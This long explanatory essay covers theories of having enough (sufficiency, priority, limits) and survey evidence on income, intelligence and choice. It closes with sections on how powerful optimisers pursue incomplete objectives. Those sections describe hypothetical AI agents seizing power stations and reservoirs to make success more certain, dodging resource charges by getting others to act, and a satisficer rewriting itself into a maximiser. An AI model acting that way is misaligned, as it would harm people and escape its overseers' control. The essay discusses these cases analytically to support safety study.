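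One possible fix is to count each additional beneficiary for less when the beneficiaries are well off. Crisp tests this with the Beverly Hills case, in which someone can give fine wine either to ten rich people at welfare level 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90, and each recipient would gain 2 points. If the discount for numbers is strong enough, the wine goes to the ten, which he finds absurd. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour the merely rich. He concludes that priority for the worse off disappears at some level of welfare.

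Crisp explains where priority disappears by appealing to an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off. On his view, non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold of compassion take absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Below the threshold, benefits matter more when they are larger, go to more people, or go to people who are worse off. Above it, nobody has priority. Crisp suggests that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is "plausibly more than enough, for any being."

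The argument depends heavily on the Beverly Hills case, which is hard to judge. The levels are supposed to measure how well people's lives go, but wine and Beverly Hills make readers think of money. A person at level 80 might be rich and lonely. A supporter of the priority view can also say that the rich have a claim so slight that readers overlook it. *Egalitarianism defended* (2003) argues against another of Crisp's premises, that a feature of an outcome which makes someone worse off can count in the outcome's favour only if it makes someone else better off. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa specifies the case in three ways, examines how readers' intuitions change, and proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one that moves with what is fair relative to other people.

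### Where the threshold lies and how much changes there

Nussbaum sets a separate threshold for each of ten capabilities rather than one for welfare as a whole, so a large income does not make up for having no vote. Separate thresholds fit the idea of a constitutional guarantee better than a single score does, but a state that cannot afford to meet all ten still has to choose among them. Richard Arneson objected that he could see no unique level, "not even a broad thick line", at which a person has enough. Crisp proposes that a person has enough when a spectator would stop feeling compassion for them, but this leaves the difficulty of saying when that would happen.

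Crisp's own examples illustrate the difficulty. He argues that needs cannot set the threshold, because compassion would still favour some transfers from the very rich to people whose needs are only just met. If the threshold is instead an absolute level of welfare, say 5, a contented dog might fall below it at 3, while people in considerable pain are above it at 6. Giving the dog better biscuits would then take priority over relieving the pain of a thousand people. Crisp is prepared to consider accepting this, but many readers will take it as evidence that his view gives the threshold too much weight.

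The threshold also has odd effects close to it. If it is set at 25, Crisp's principle gives raising one person from 22 to 24 priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp replies that the worst-off person does have a special claim to be helped. But it is hard to see why the claim of a person at 24 should outweigh the claims of everyone at 26, when a small measurement error could reverse their positions.

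Two proposals make the threshold less abrupt. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weak sufficiency view on which the extra weight for the worse off shrinks continuously to zero as they approach the threshold. Suppose that in the council's case a point at level x counts for 1 + 3(6 − x) below the threshold and for 1 above it. With a budget of 12, the best result is 12 for A and 5 for B. Once B reaches 5, a further point for B counts for 4 and costs 4, so the money does as much good spent on A. This removes the sudden jump at the threshold, but it leaves B, who is expensive to help, below it.

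The philosopher Liam Shields keeps the threshold but drops the claim that nothing above it matters. His "shift thesis" is that once people have enough, the weight of our reasons to benefit them further begins to change at a different rate. In a simple, stronger version, the weight drops suddenly at the threshold. If a point below 6 counts five times as much as a point above it, the council brings both people to 6 and spends the last 2 on A, who reaches 8. If it counts only three times as much, A gets everything, because helping B costs four times as much.

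Shields's reply therefore answers the objection that sufficiency is indifferent to everyone above the threshold, but it also lets a high enough cost override the guarantee. *Why not More Equality?* interprets him as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold, which leaves room for other principles there. The result is close to Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them. Timmer likewise allows a sufficiency view to add another rule above or below the threshold, such as an egalitarian or utilitarian one.

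### People whom no affordable sum brings to the threshold

Suppose A and B have both reached 6, and C, who has a rare disease, is at 2. Each point for C costs 100, so bringing C to 6 would cost 400. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, the council must spend all its money on C until C reaches 6. If it has only 12, C gains about a tenth of a point. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits might allow the council to spend that 12 on A or B instead, but it would not allow this with 390, which would raise C by almost 4 points.

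Real societies always have such cases, since some illnesses respond a little to any amount of treatment. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that absolute priority for them would leave nobody with anything above the minimum. According to the article, Crisp's chocolate example hides this because trivial losses add up. Imagine that the 15,000 people at level 98 give up one point each to treat ten patients, and that this choice keeps recurring. If the threshold is 50, they fall to it after 48 rounds. By then they have lost 720,000 points between them, and 480 patients have gained 24,000. Some people will still think the sacrifice is right, but it is no longer trivial.

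Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, argues that absolute priority for providing enough is excessive in four ways, which concern:

- the size of the benefits;
- the number of people who receive them;
- responsibility and desert;
- distribution above the threshold.

He suggests that supporters of sufficiency should balance it against other considerations instead. The council would then have to decide how much weight to give C's claim, which absolute priority was supposed to settle.

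The other rules differ in when C gets help. A council that maximises the sum of the scores doesn't help C while anyone cheaper to help can still gain. Under the sum of logarithms, it starts helping C when A has reached 200 and B has reached 50, and under the sum of 1/x, when A has reached 20 and B has reached 10. If it counts only how many people reach the threshold, it gives C nothing unless it can afford the whole 400. Timmer notes that such a view may even favour benefiting someone well above the threshold over prolonging a dying patient's life by one minute.

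Defining "enough" by what each person can achieve might help. On Jeff McMahan's notion of "fortune", which Crisp discusses, how well an individual is doing depends partly on the lives open to them, given their psychological capacities. A lower threshold for C would make the problem affordable, but only by counting C as having enough because C cannot have more. Nussbaum rejects this approach for people with disabilities. She would instead keep the same threshold for everyone and admit that society has not met it. This acknowledges more openly what C lacks, but it doesn't settle how much the council should spend.

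### An upper limit on wealth

Ingrid Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Her case is largely instrumental. Money beyond what a flourishing life requires does little for its owner, could meet other people's urgent needs, and can buy political influence.

A ceiling can achieve some of what a threshold does. If the council maximises the sum of the scores but may not raise A above 10, it has 6 left to spend on B, who reaches 5.5. With a ceiling of 8, B reaches 6. But the ceiling has to be set at the right level, and it helps B only because there is nobody else whose score the council could raise more cheaply.

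Robeyns's limit applies to wealth, so it does not imply that anyone can have too much education or too many real options. The argument about political influence would justify a limit even if every extra million made its owner happier. The argument about urgent needs weakens once everyone's needs are met.

*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* suggests that supporters of sufficiency also have reasons to accept an upper limit. It responds to the objection that they seem to have none if they accept the negative thesis that distribution above the threshold doesn't matter. One reason for a limit is that great wealth can push other people below the threshold, for example when rich donors persuade a government to close public clinics. Critics of limitarianism doubt that anyone can measure objectively how much money a good life requires. They also expect people to keep seeking and abusing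 political power after a limit is in place.

### Enough for each person when more people can exist

The council had a fixed number of residents, but if an agent can also create people, a threshold for each person does not limit total value. Suppose that a life with enough is worth 1 point, that having more than enough adds nothing, and that creating and supporting such a life takes 10 units of resources. Then 1,000 units produce 100 points of value and a million units produce 100,000. Total value rises in proportion to resources, even though the value of each life is capped at 1. Utilitarianism that adds up happy lives is unbounded for the same reason, as Forethought notes.

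A supporter of sufficiency can avoid this by aiming to minimise the number of people who lack enough, rather than maximise the number who have it. The two aims are equivalent when the population is fixed. If it can grow, the maximising aim has no limit, while the minimising aim is fully met once everyone has enough. Raz's claim that moral principles are satiable fits the minimising aim much better.

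But an empty world also contains nobody who lacks enough, so the painless disappearance of humanity would completely achieve the goal of minimising the number of such people. To avoid that result, supporters of the goal need a further reason to want people to exist. If the reason is that each good life adds value, the total value again has no limit. They could instead say that it is good for humanity to continue but no better for it to be larger, or that each extra life adds less value as the population grows.

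Critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, don't set a limit either, because an agent with enough resources can keep adding lives above that level.

### Whether the value of the future is linear or bounded in resources

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought asks the same question about civilisation as a whole: how the greatest value humanity could achieve depends on the resources it controls. The paper defines value in terms of gambles. A very good future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between the very good future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. The shape of the curve relating value to resources therefore determines which risks are worth taking to gain more resources.

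On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The linear view therefore favours a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Even a guaranteed ideal society throughout the Milky Way would be worth only about 1/200,000 as much as that gamble.

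Many people find this fanatical, which is one of the main reasons for thinking that value has a ceiling. The effect of a ceiling depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over a tiny interval, a curve is almost straight. On the curve 100(1 − e^(−x/10)), someone who starts at x = 50 and adds 0.01 units gets 99.95 per cent as much value from the second half of the addition as from the first. Someone who holds this view would therefore act almost exactly like someone who thinks value is linear. The argument fails if humanity is alone or nearly so, because its contribution would then make up most of the total.

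A ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If that ceiling is low enough to match common sense, a utopia limited to the solar system might already achieve most of the available value. Forethought objects that such a view can rank one prospect above another even when the other is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness. Forethought also raises a problem with how the view combines good and bad things.

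One method applies separate ceilings to good and bad. Suppose that good lives around one star are enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling on good, and that bad lives count symmetrically. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could be almost at the ceiling on good, yet one star system of misery would remove more than half of that value. If the ceiling on bad is higher than the ceiling on good, or if there is none, even less misery would do this. The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by flourishing elsewhere, then has zero value, and adding a single happy star system makes it a mostly great future.

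Both results are strange, but they count against these particular ways of adding up value more than against the idea of a ceiling. Someone who is sure that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future is not worth the risk of extinction may reasonably keep the ceiling and look for a better formula. However, nobody has yet specified a bounded view that avoids all of these problems. The linear view is simple, and its main drawback is that it implies we should take such gambles.

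When people divide their confidence among several views, the best plan still depends on how they compare value across those views. In one example, Forethought gives equal credence to an unbounded view and two bounded ones, scoring extinction 0 and the best feasible future 1 on each. A solar-system utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, for an average of about 0.53. A guaranteed solar-system utopia is therefore slightly better than a 50% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. This assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. If it matters more on the unbounded view, that view gets more weight and riskier plans look better. Forethought compares a cautious plan with a risky one under several such assumptions, and their ranking depends on which assumption is used.

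Even if most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, people may still reach those futures by aiming for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

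## What surveys and studies of people show about having enough

Crisp thought that eighty years of high-quality life was plausibly more than enough for anyone. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how long they would like to live, and how happy, free and intelligent they would like to be. Other researchers have compared how people with more or less of a good are doing, or have varied the number of options in an experiment and recorded what people chose. None of these methods directly measures how valuable a good is.

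### Ideal amounts of happiness, freedom and intelligence

*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey et al., 2018) tested an assumption economists and philosophers often make, that people would choose the highest possible level of a good thing if nothing stood in their way. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, people marked their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). They also gave their ideal IQ and lifespan, with no upper limit on either.

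The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* reports that participants' ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which roughly one person in 44 exceeds. On average, participants wanted to live to 90, and when they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose to only 120. Many more participants chose the maximum for health than for happiness.

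The researchers had predicted lower ideals in "holistic" cultures, where people put more emphasis on contradiction, change and context. Participants in the places they classed as holistic (China, Hong Kong, India and Japan) did choose lower levels of every good for themselves. Collectivism is an unlikely explanation, because participants in the Philippines and Indonesia, which the researchers classed as collectivist but not holistic, answered much like people in other non-holistic countries. The gap disappeared when participants rated ideals for society, such as equality of opportunity and technological advancement, which suggests that people in holistic cultures weren't simply avoiding high numbers.

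A scale that ends at "maximum" may still lead to moderate answers everywhere. Total happiness could mean being cheerful at a friend's funeral, and total freedom could include the freedom to pollute a neighbour's river. Someone who marks 75 for such reasons is not rejecting anything they consider good. People also gave moderate answers to the questions about IQ and lifespan, which had no upper limit, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation. But for those questions they had familiar numbers to start from, such as the average IQ of 100 and the age at which grandparents die.

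Averages also don't show how many people want the maximum, since a mean of 75 could come from half the participants choosing 100 and half choosing 50. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) gives a breakdown for life satisfaction among 12,819 people in 49 countries. Participants rated how strongly an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements such as being satisfied with life. Only about 15 per cent put the ideal at the maximum. About 25 per cent did not want to be happier than they were, although they were below the maximum. In Germany, 86 per cent thought the ideal was at least "very happy", while in Bhutan 81.5 per cent placed it lower.

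In the same data, countries with higher ideals had happier people, with a correlation of 0.83. Higher ideals may make people happier, or people may hold higher ideals where happiness is common. If the second explanation is right, people's ideals will rise as they get used to having more.

Even a stable preference for less would not show that less is better. Someone who asks for 120 years may be picturing centuries without their current friends, and so may fear losing company rather than think that a longer life isn't worth having. People may also want less of one good to leave room for another. Krys and colleagues note that being satisfied may conflict with the Japanese value of constant self-improvement, so someone may reject complete satisfaction because they want to keep getting better. People can also be mistaken about what would be good for them, though Hornsey, writing for SPSP, a society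 of social psychologists, suggests that participants may have "accurate intuitions" about a fulfilling life, since very high levels of many good things seem to backfire. For intelligence, researchers can check this against how people's lives turn out.

### Whether the benefits of cognitive ability level off

If an IQ of 130 were best, people with higher IQs should do worse. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the common belief that higher ability stops helping, or starts to harm, beyond an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four long-running studies that measured the ability of 48,558 young people in the United States and Britain and followed them into later life.

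People with higher ability did better on most occupational, educational, health and social outcomes. A straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 per cent on average, and the curves that looked larger did not reappear in other cohorts or later survey waves. The researchers found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no downside to having more.

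This is strong evidence against a plateau at 120, but much weaker evidence about the far end of the range. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a representative sample of this size contains about 1,100 people above 130, about 65 above 145 and one or two above 160, so a sharp fall at 160 would barely change the overall fit. Studies of gifted students add a little evidence about high scorers. According to *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, earlier research found that ability still predicts academic performance within the top 1 per cent.

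The IQ scale also makes the shape hard to interpret. Test designers set the average at 100 and space the scores according to how rare they are. Nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 145 is as large an improvement in reasoning as the step from 100 to 115, so a straight line on this scale could be a curve on another. Even when an outcome rises in a straight line, its value may not. If ability raises earnings steadily but each extra dollar matters less than the last, each further gain in ability adds less value through earnings.

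Happiness may be an exception to the benefits of higher ability. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* likewise found no sign of a bend, but its genetic analysis suggests that intelligence lowers wellbeing. The method treats inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, since chance largely determines which ones a child gets from its parents. It works only if the variants linked to intelligence affect wellbeing only through intelligence. If the finding is right, more intelligent people could have better careers and health and still be slightly less content. That would be a drawback of intelligence in general and would not mark a level that counts as enough.

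*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to show a plateau in cognitive ability among high-earning Swedish men. It compared the earnings of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. According to the result quoted in Marginal Revolution's 2023 post of the same title, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

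But the study measured how able high earners are, which does not tell us how much ability helps. Suppose a town has 10 gifted people and 90 others. Each gifted person has a 1 in 5 chance of a well-paid job, and everyone else has a 1 in 45 chance. On average, two gifted people and two others get such jobs. If one of these four then becomes very rich by pure luck, the very rich will be no more gifted on average than the merely well paid. Yet a gifted person is still nine times as likely as anyone else to become very rich. The plateau is also in dispute, because *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports a relationship that gets steeper near the top, whether one starts from ability or from earnings.

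### Income and happiness

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to Gallup's daily survey of US residents. They reported that happiness rose with the logarithm of income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth published data from 33,391 employed US adults, whose smartphones had prompted them several times a day to report how they felt at that moment. Their average happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000 a year.

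The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They traced part of the disagreement to Gallup's yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment during much of the previous day. In the high income groups, the average score for such positive feelings was 89 per cent of the maximum, so the survey could hardly distinguish contented people from delighted ones, though it could still detect misery.

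Killingsworth's finer scale also showed a plateau, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people at each income. Their happiness rose quickly with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that, perhaps because money does little to relieve bereavement or depression. For people in the middle, happiness kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of income. Among the happiest 30 per cent, the gains grew larger above $100,000.

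All of these effects are small. At a household income of $250,000, the median score was about five points higher, out of 100, than at $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, or roughly 1.2 points per doubling. Going from $125,000 to $250,000 brings about the same gain as going from $15,000 to $30,000, but takes more than eight times as much extra money. The scores follow the logarithmic curve that Bernoulli proposed. However, the data compare different people, so they do not show how a pay rise would affect any one of them.

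Even the plateau among unhappy people is uncertain. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that the joint team took the $100,000 break from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump suddenly at that income. When Arslan estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line.

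*Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) shows how much such choices affect the results. It compares models in which average happiness can jump at a chosen income with models in which the line relating happiness to income can only bend there. All the models use data from the same 33,391 people and measure income on a logarithmic scale.

| What the model allows | Income at which it happens | Average happiness above that income |
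|---|---|---|
| Jump | $100,000 | Keeps rising |
| Jump | $200,000 | Flat |
| Bend | $200,000 | Keeps rising |
| Bend | $300,000 | Roughly flat |
| Bend | $500,000 | Flat or falling, with wide uncertainty |

Among the models with a bend, the one that bends at $500,000 fits best. But the survey grouped everyone above $500,000 into one bracket, so the estimate for them is based on a single average.

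Most surveys include few rich people. *The Happiness of Millionaires* cites one large panel in which only 0.67 per cent of respondents had incomes over $120,000. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth therefore compared 33,269 people of varied incomes with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction at close to 6 on a seven-point scale, while people on low incomes rated theirs just above 4. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

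The higher satisfaction of the wealthy is evidence against a plateau at a comfortable salary. It is compatible with each extra dollar adding less satisfaction, because the wealthy also had vastly more money than the middle earners. The groups came from separate surveys, and satisfied people may be better at getting rich.

Killingsworth thinks much of the benefit of higher income comes through agency. In The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?*, he describes control as one of the most important links between money and happiness. People who earn more are happier outside work but no happier during it, which makes sense if money mainly gives them more say over their free time. If he is right, extra agency helps even people who already have more of it than most.

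### Experiments with the number of options

Dworkin argued that extra options can leave a person worse off. In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published experiments that seemed to show this. In one, they set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket with either 6 or 24 jams. According to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3 per cent bought jam after seeing 24 kinds and 30 per cent after seeing 6. The larger display therefore led to about 2 buyers per hundred passers-by, compared with 12 for the smaller one.

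*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) also describes the pair's experiment with chocolates. People who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. At the end, 12 per cent of those who saw 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw 6.

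Other researchers struggled to repeat these results. Scheibehenne found no such effect with jam in an upscale German supermarket, and Greifeneder found none with chocolates in a laboratory. With Todd, they then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments involving 5,036 participants. The small sets in these experiments averaged 7 options and the large sets 34. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero. Results varied widely, though, and in some experiments people with more options were more satisfied or more likely to choose something.

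Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, looked for the conditions that explain this variation. They found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to choose with little effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant.

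The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that a longer wine list lowers satisfaction by 10 points among novices and raises it by 10 among experts. A review with equal numbers of each will find no average effect, even though satisfaction would fall by 10 points in a restaurant full of novices. An average near zero therefore counts against any general rule that people are better off with fewer options, but the number of options can still matter to particular groups.

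Later experiments have also had mixed results. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a trial on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba with more than 1.6 million customers. Each had asked about a product without buying it, and received a message recommending one to four products. Messages with two products led to the most purchases, and those with three or four did worse. But customers could still browse the rest of the site, so the trial varied only how many products a message showed, not how many were available to buy. Sales also measure the seller's success, and a customer who bought nothing may have been glad to keep the money.

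Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, studied a choice that matters more to the person making it. They offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises, and participants could decline any of them. Having several exercises to choose from more than tripled the odds of doing one. Compared with a single exercise, satisfaction with the decision was 0.24 standard deviations higher with 4 and 0.36 higher with 16. The first three extra options seemed to add twice as much as the next twelve, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The researchers had expected anxious people to do worse with 16 options, but found tentative evidence that they did better.

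*Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, a study of brain activity and eye movements, found that lowering the mental effort of comparing options did not reduce overload. This is unexpected if overload comes from that effort, because easier comparison should then let people benefit from a longer list. An adviser who sorted the options for free might therefore help less than expected.

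These experiments are better evidence about how to present options than about how much agency is enough. A supermarket could display 6 of its 24 jams and fetch the others on request, which would simplify the display and leave customers with almost exactly the same choice. No experiment of this kind has given people more control over where they live, what work they do or how their country is governed, and then looked for a point at which they had too much.

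### Amounts that nobody has yet had

The evidence covers much smaller amounts than a powerful AI might be able to give people, such as lifespans of many centuries, abilities that no human has had, or the resources of other stars. The choice experiments compared about 7 options with about 34, and most of the income data come from households earning less than $500,000. People asked for their ideal IQ can picture 130 because they have met clever people, but nobody can picture 1,000 in the same way, and an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning on a scale that ranks humans against one another.

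Extending a curve beyond the data is risky because very different curves can nearly match within the observed range. Let x be income in thousands of dollars. Both 1.78 ln(x/15) and 20.4(1 − (15/x)^0.1) start at zero at $15,000 and rise to about 5 points at $250,000. Between those incomes they never differ by more than 0.2 points, which is too little for a survey like Killingsworth's to detect. At higher incomes they diverge, because the first rises without limit while the second stays below 20.4 points. The first gives about 20 points at a billion dollars and 44 at a million billion, compared with about 14 and 19 for the second.

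Surveying richer people would not fully solve this problem. On a happiness scale that stops at 100, every curve must eventually level off, even if people's lives keep getting better. Answers to Gallup's yes-or-no questions levelled off in the same way at much lower incomes.

The studies also compare individuals within a society that otherwise stays the same. A rich person can hire a cook because other people need the wages, and a clever applicant gets the job partly by being cleverer than the rest. If an AI multiplied everyone's wealth and intelligence at once, nobody's rank would change, though everyone might gain from better medicine and new discoveries. A curve relating individual income to happiness cannot show how large those shared gains would be.

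## What a powerful optimiser does with each kind of objective

Surveys cannot establish how valuable a good becomes in amounts that nobody has had. Engineers who build a system able to produce such amounts must still give it an objective, and they can use mathematics to work out where some objectives lead even when nobody knows the true value curve. Most of the results concern idealised agents that search their options thoroughly, so they describe the direction in which optimisation pushes rather than the behaviour of any particular system.

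### Objectives that leave out something valued

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to change the world. The person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each, but physical limits mean the robot eventually has to lower one good to raise another. The person gives the robot a score to raise that depends on only some of the goods. The robot raises this score to its highest possible value, or for ever if there isn't one.

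Suppose a city wants fast travel and quiet, and asks an AI system to manage its traffic. Let x be speed and y be quiet, where zero is the level residents find just tolerable. Each further gain in speed or quiet adds less value, and the value of each has a ceiling. The total value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). The sum of x and y cannot exceed 4. The city starts at x = 1 and y = 3, and scores the system on speed alone.

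| Speed (the score) | Quiet | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |

The score rises at every step, but only the first step helps the residents, who had quiet to spare. The second cancels that gain. After that, extra speed is worth almost nothing to them, and each loss of quiet hurts more than the last.

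The theorem generalises this pattern. For any level of value, however low, a robot that fully optimises an incomplete score will end up at or below that level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or bad. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states that are at least as good as any given level must be compact.) Second, an omitted good must be able to fall far enough. If traffic noise could never push quiet below 0, the city would end at 0.98, which is worse than where it started but not disastrous. The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, a robot could optimise some incomplete score while repeatedly returning to an acceptable state.

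Diminishing value is one reason why leaving a good out of the score does so much harm. If residents valued both goods linearly, with a total value of x + y, the system could trade quiet for speed indefinitely and the total would stay at 4. Someone who thinks that human goods have diminishing value therefore has more reason to fear an incomplete score.

Increasingly steep trade-offs can have the same effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score the system only on the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so each further increase in one takes more from the others. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises its score,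 the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 when the score reaches its maximum.

Putting a ceiling on the score does not solve the problem. The theorem covers every continuous score that keeps rising with the goods it includes, even 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. A score that stopped rising at x = 2 would fall outside the theorem, because the system would gain nothing from more speed. But that score would give the system no reason to protect quiet. A city with speed 2 and quiet −50 would score as well as one with speed 2 and quiet 2.

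Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned good exactly as it is, so that a gain in a well-chosen score is always a real gain. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the score as the world changes. City officials could reward speed while it is scarce and stop the system when both goods reach 2, where a little more of either is worth the same.

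They prove that such supervision can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing, works slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their revisions. If the robot might waste things, the best people can guarantee is no improvement, by switching it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The concern is fair because engineers rarely leave a system to optimise one fixed score indefinitely. The theorem also does not show how far they can safely optimise.

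### Why nobody can locate the turning point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand when optimising a proxy will start to do harm. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their argument starts from the premises that developers cannot write down everything they want and that training does not produce a system that perfectly satisfies even what they did write down. Training falls short because data are finite, models have limited capacity, and the process stops before it finds the best solution.

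Whether these gaps matter under strong optimisation depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme successes. Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest score, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Nearly all plans have negligible errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 10. One in a million has a true value of −100 and an error of 1,000, so it scores 900. If the system searches a hundred plans, it will almost certainly pick one worth close to 10, but if it searches ten million, it will almost certainly pick one worth −100.

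If the rare plans were excellent and the errors stayed small, the longer search would do better. To know which situation they are in, developers would need to know how the errors are distributed, which requires the full description of human aims that they lack. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle, either by stopping it early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

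The mathematical results behind this argument cover only certain families of distributions. The claim that the harmful case is a plausible default is a judgement based on how many things a score can leave out. The argument also makes its own remedy hard to apply, because if nobody can locate the turning point, people can't be sure that a chosen limit comes before it. People can still inspect a plan before a system carries it out and may notice that it is terrible, but this protection weakens when plans become too complicated to understand or their effects too quick to reverse.

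### A threshold does not limit the demand for certainty

A powerful optimiser can still take extreme measures when its objective asks only for enough. Suppose that an agent scores 1 if a town has enough clean water at the end of the year and 0 otherwise, so that extra water adds nothing. One plan is to repair the pumps, which takes 1 unit of resources and succeeds with probability 0.99. Another is to seize the region's power stations and reservoirs, which takes 1,000 units and succeeds with probability 0.9999. An agent that maximises its expected score will choose the second plan, because any increase in the probability of success raises that score.

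Penalising the agent for the resources it uses can make the repair a better choice than the seizure. The seizure raises the expected score by 0.0099 but uses 999 more units, so any penalty above about 0.0000099 per unit favours the repair.

| Charge per unit | Expected score for the repair | Expected score for the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.98999 | 0.9899 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.8999 |

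Whether the charge deters the seizure then depends on how accurately the meter counts resources. At a charge of 0.00001 per unit, the agent prefers the seizure if the meter records 990 units instead of 1,000. A charge of 0.0001 leaves more room for error, since the meter would have to record fewer than 100 units. But the agent will then refuse any job that needs more than 10,000 units, because the total charge would exceed the value of success.

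Engineers also have to decide what counts as a resource. Electricity and money are easy to meter, but favours, secrets and influence over officials are not. An agent charged only for what it uses directly could persuade someone else to seize the reservoirs. The charge needed to prevent a seizure also depends on how likely the repair is to succeed without one. If that chance is only even because the town's residents might switch the agent off, the charge would have to exceed 0.0005.

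### Satisficers that become or build maximisers

A satisficer does not have to maximise its chance of success. If it accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of supplying enough water, both the repair and the seizure qualify, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the repair.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If each paperclip adds one unit of utility and the level is 9, a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips is enough. But if the agent can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach the level is to become a maximiser. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's in the same position, and rewriting a few lines of code may be simpler than devising a complicated plan.

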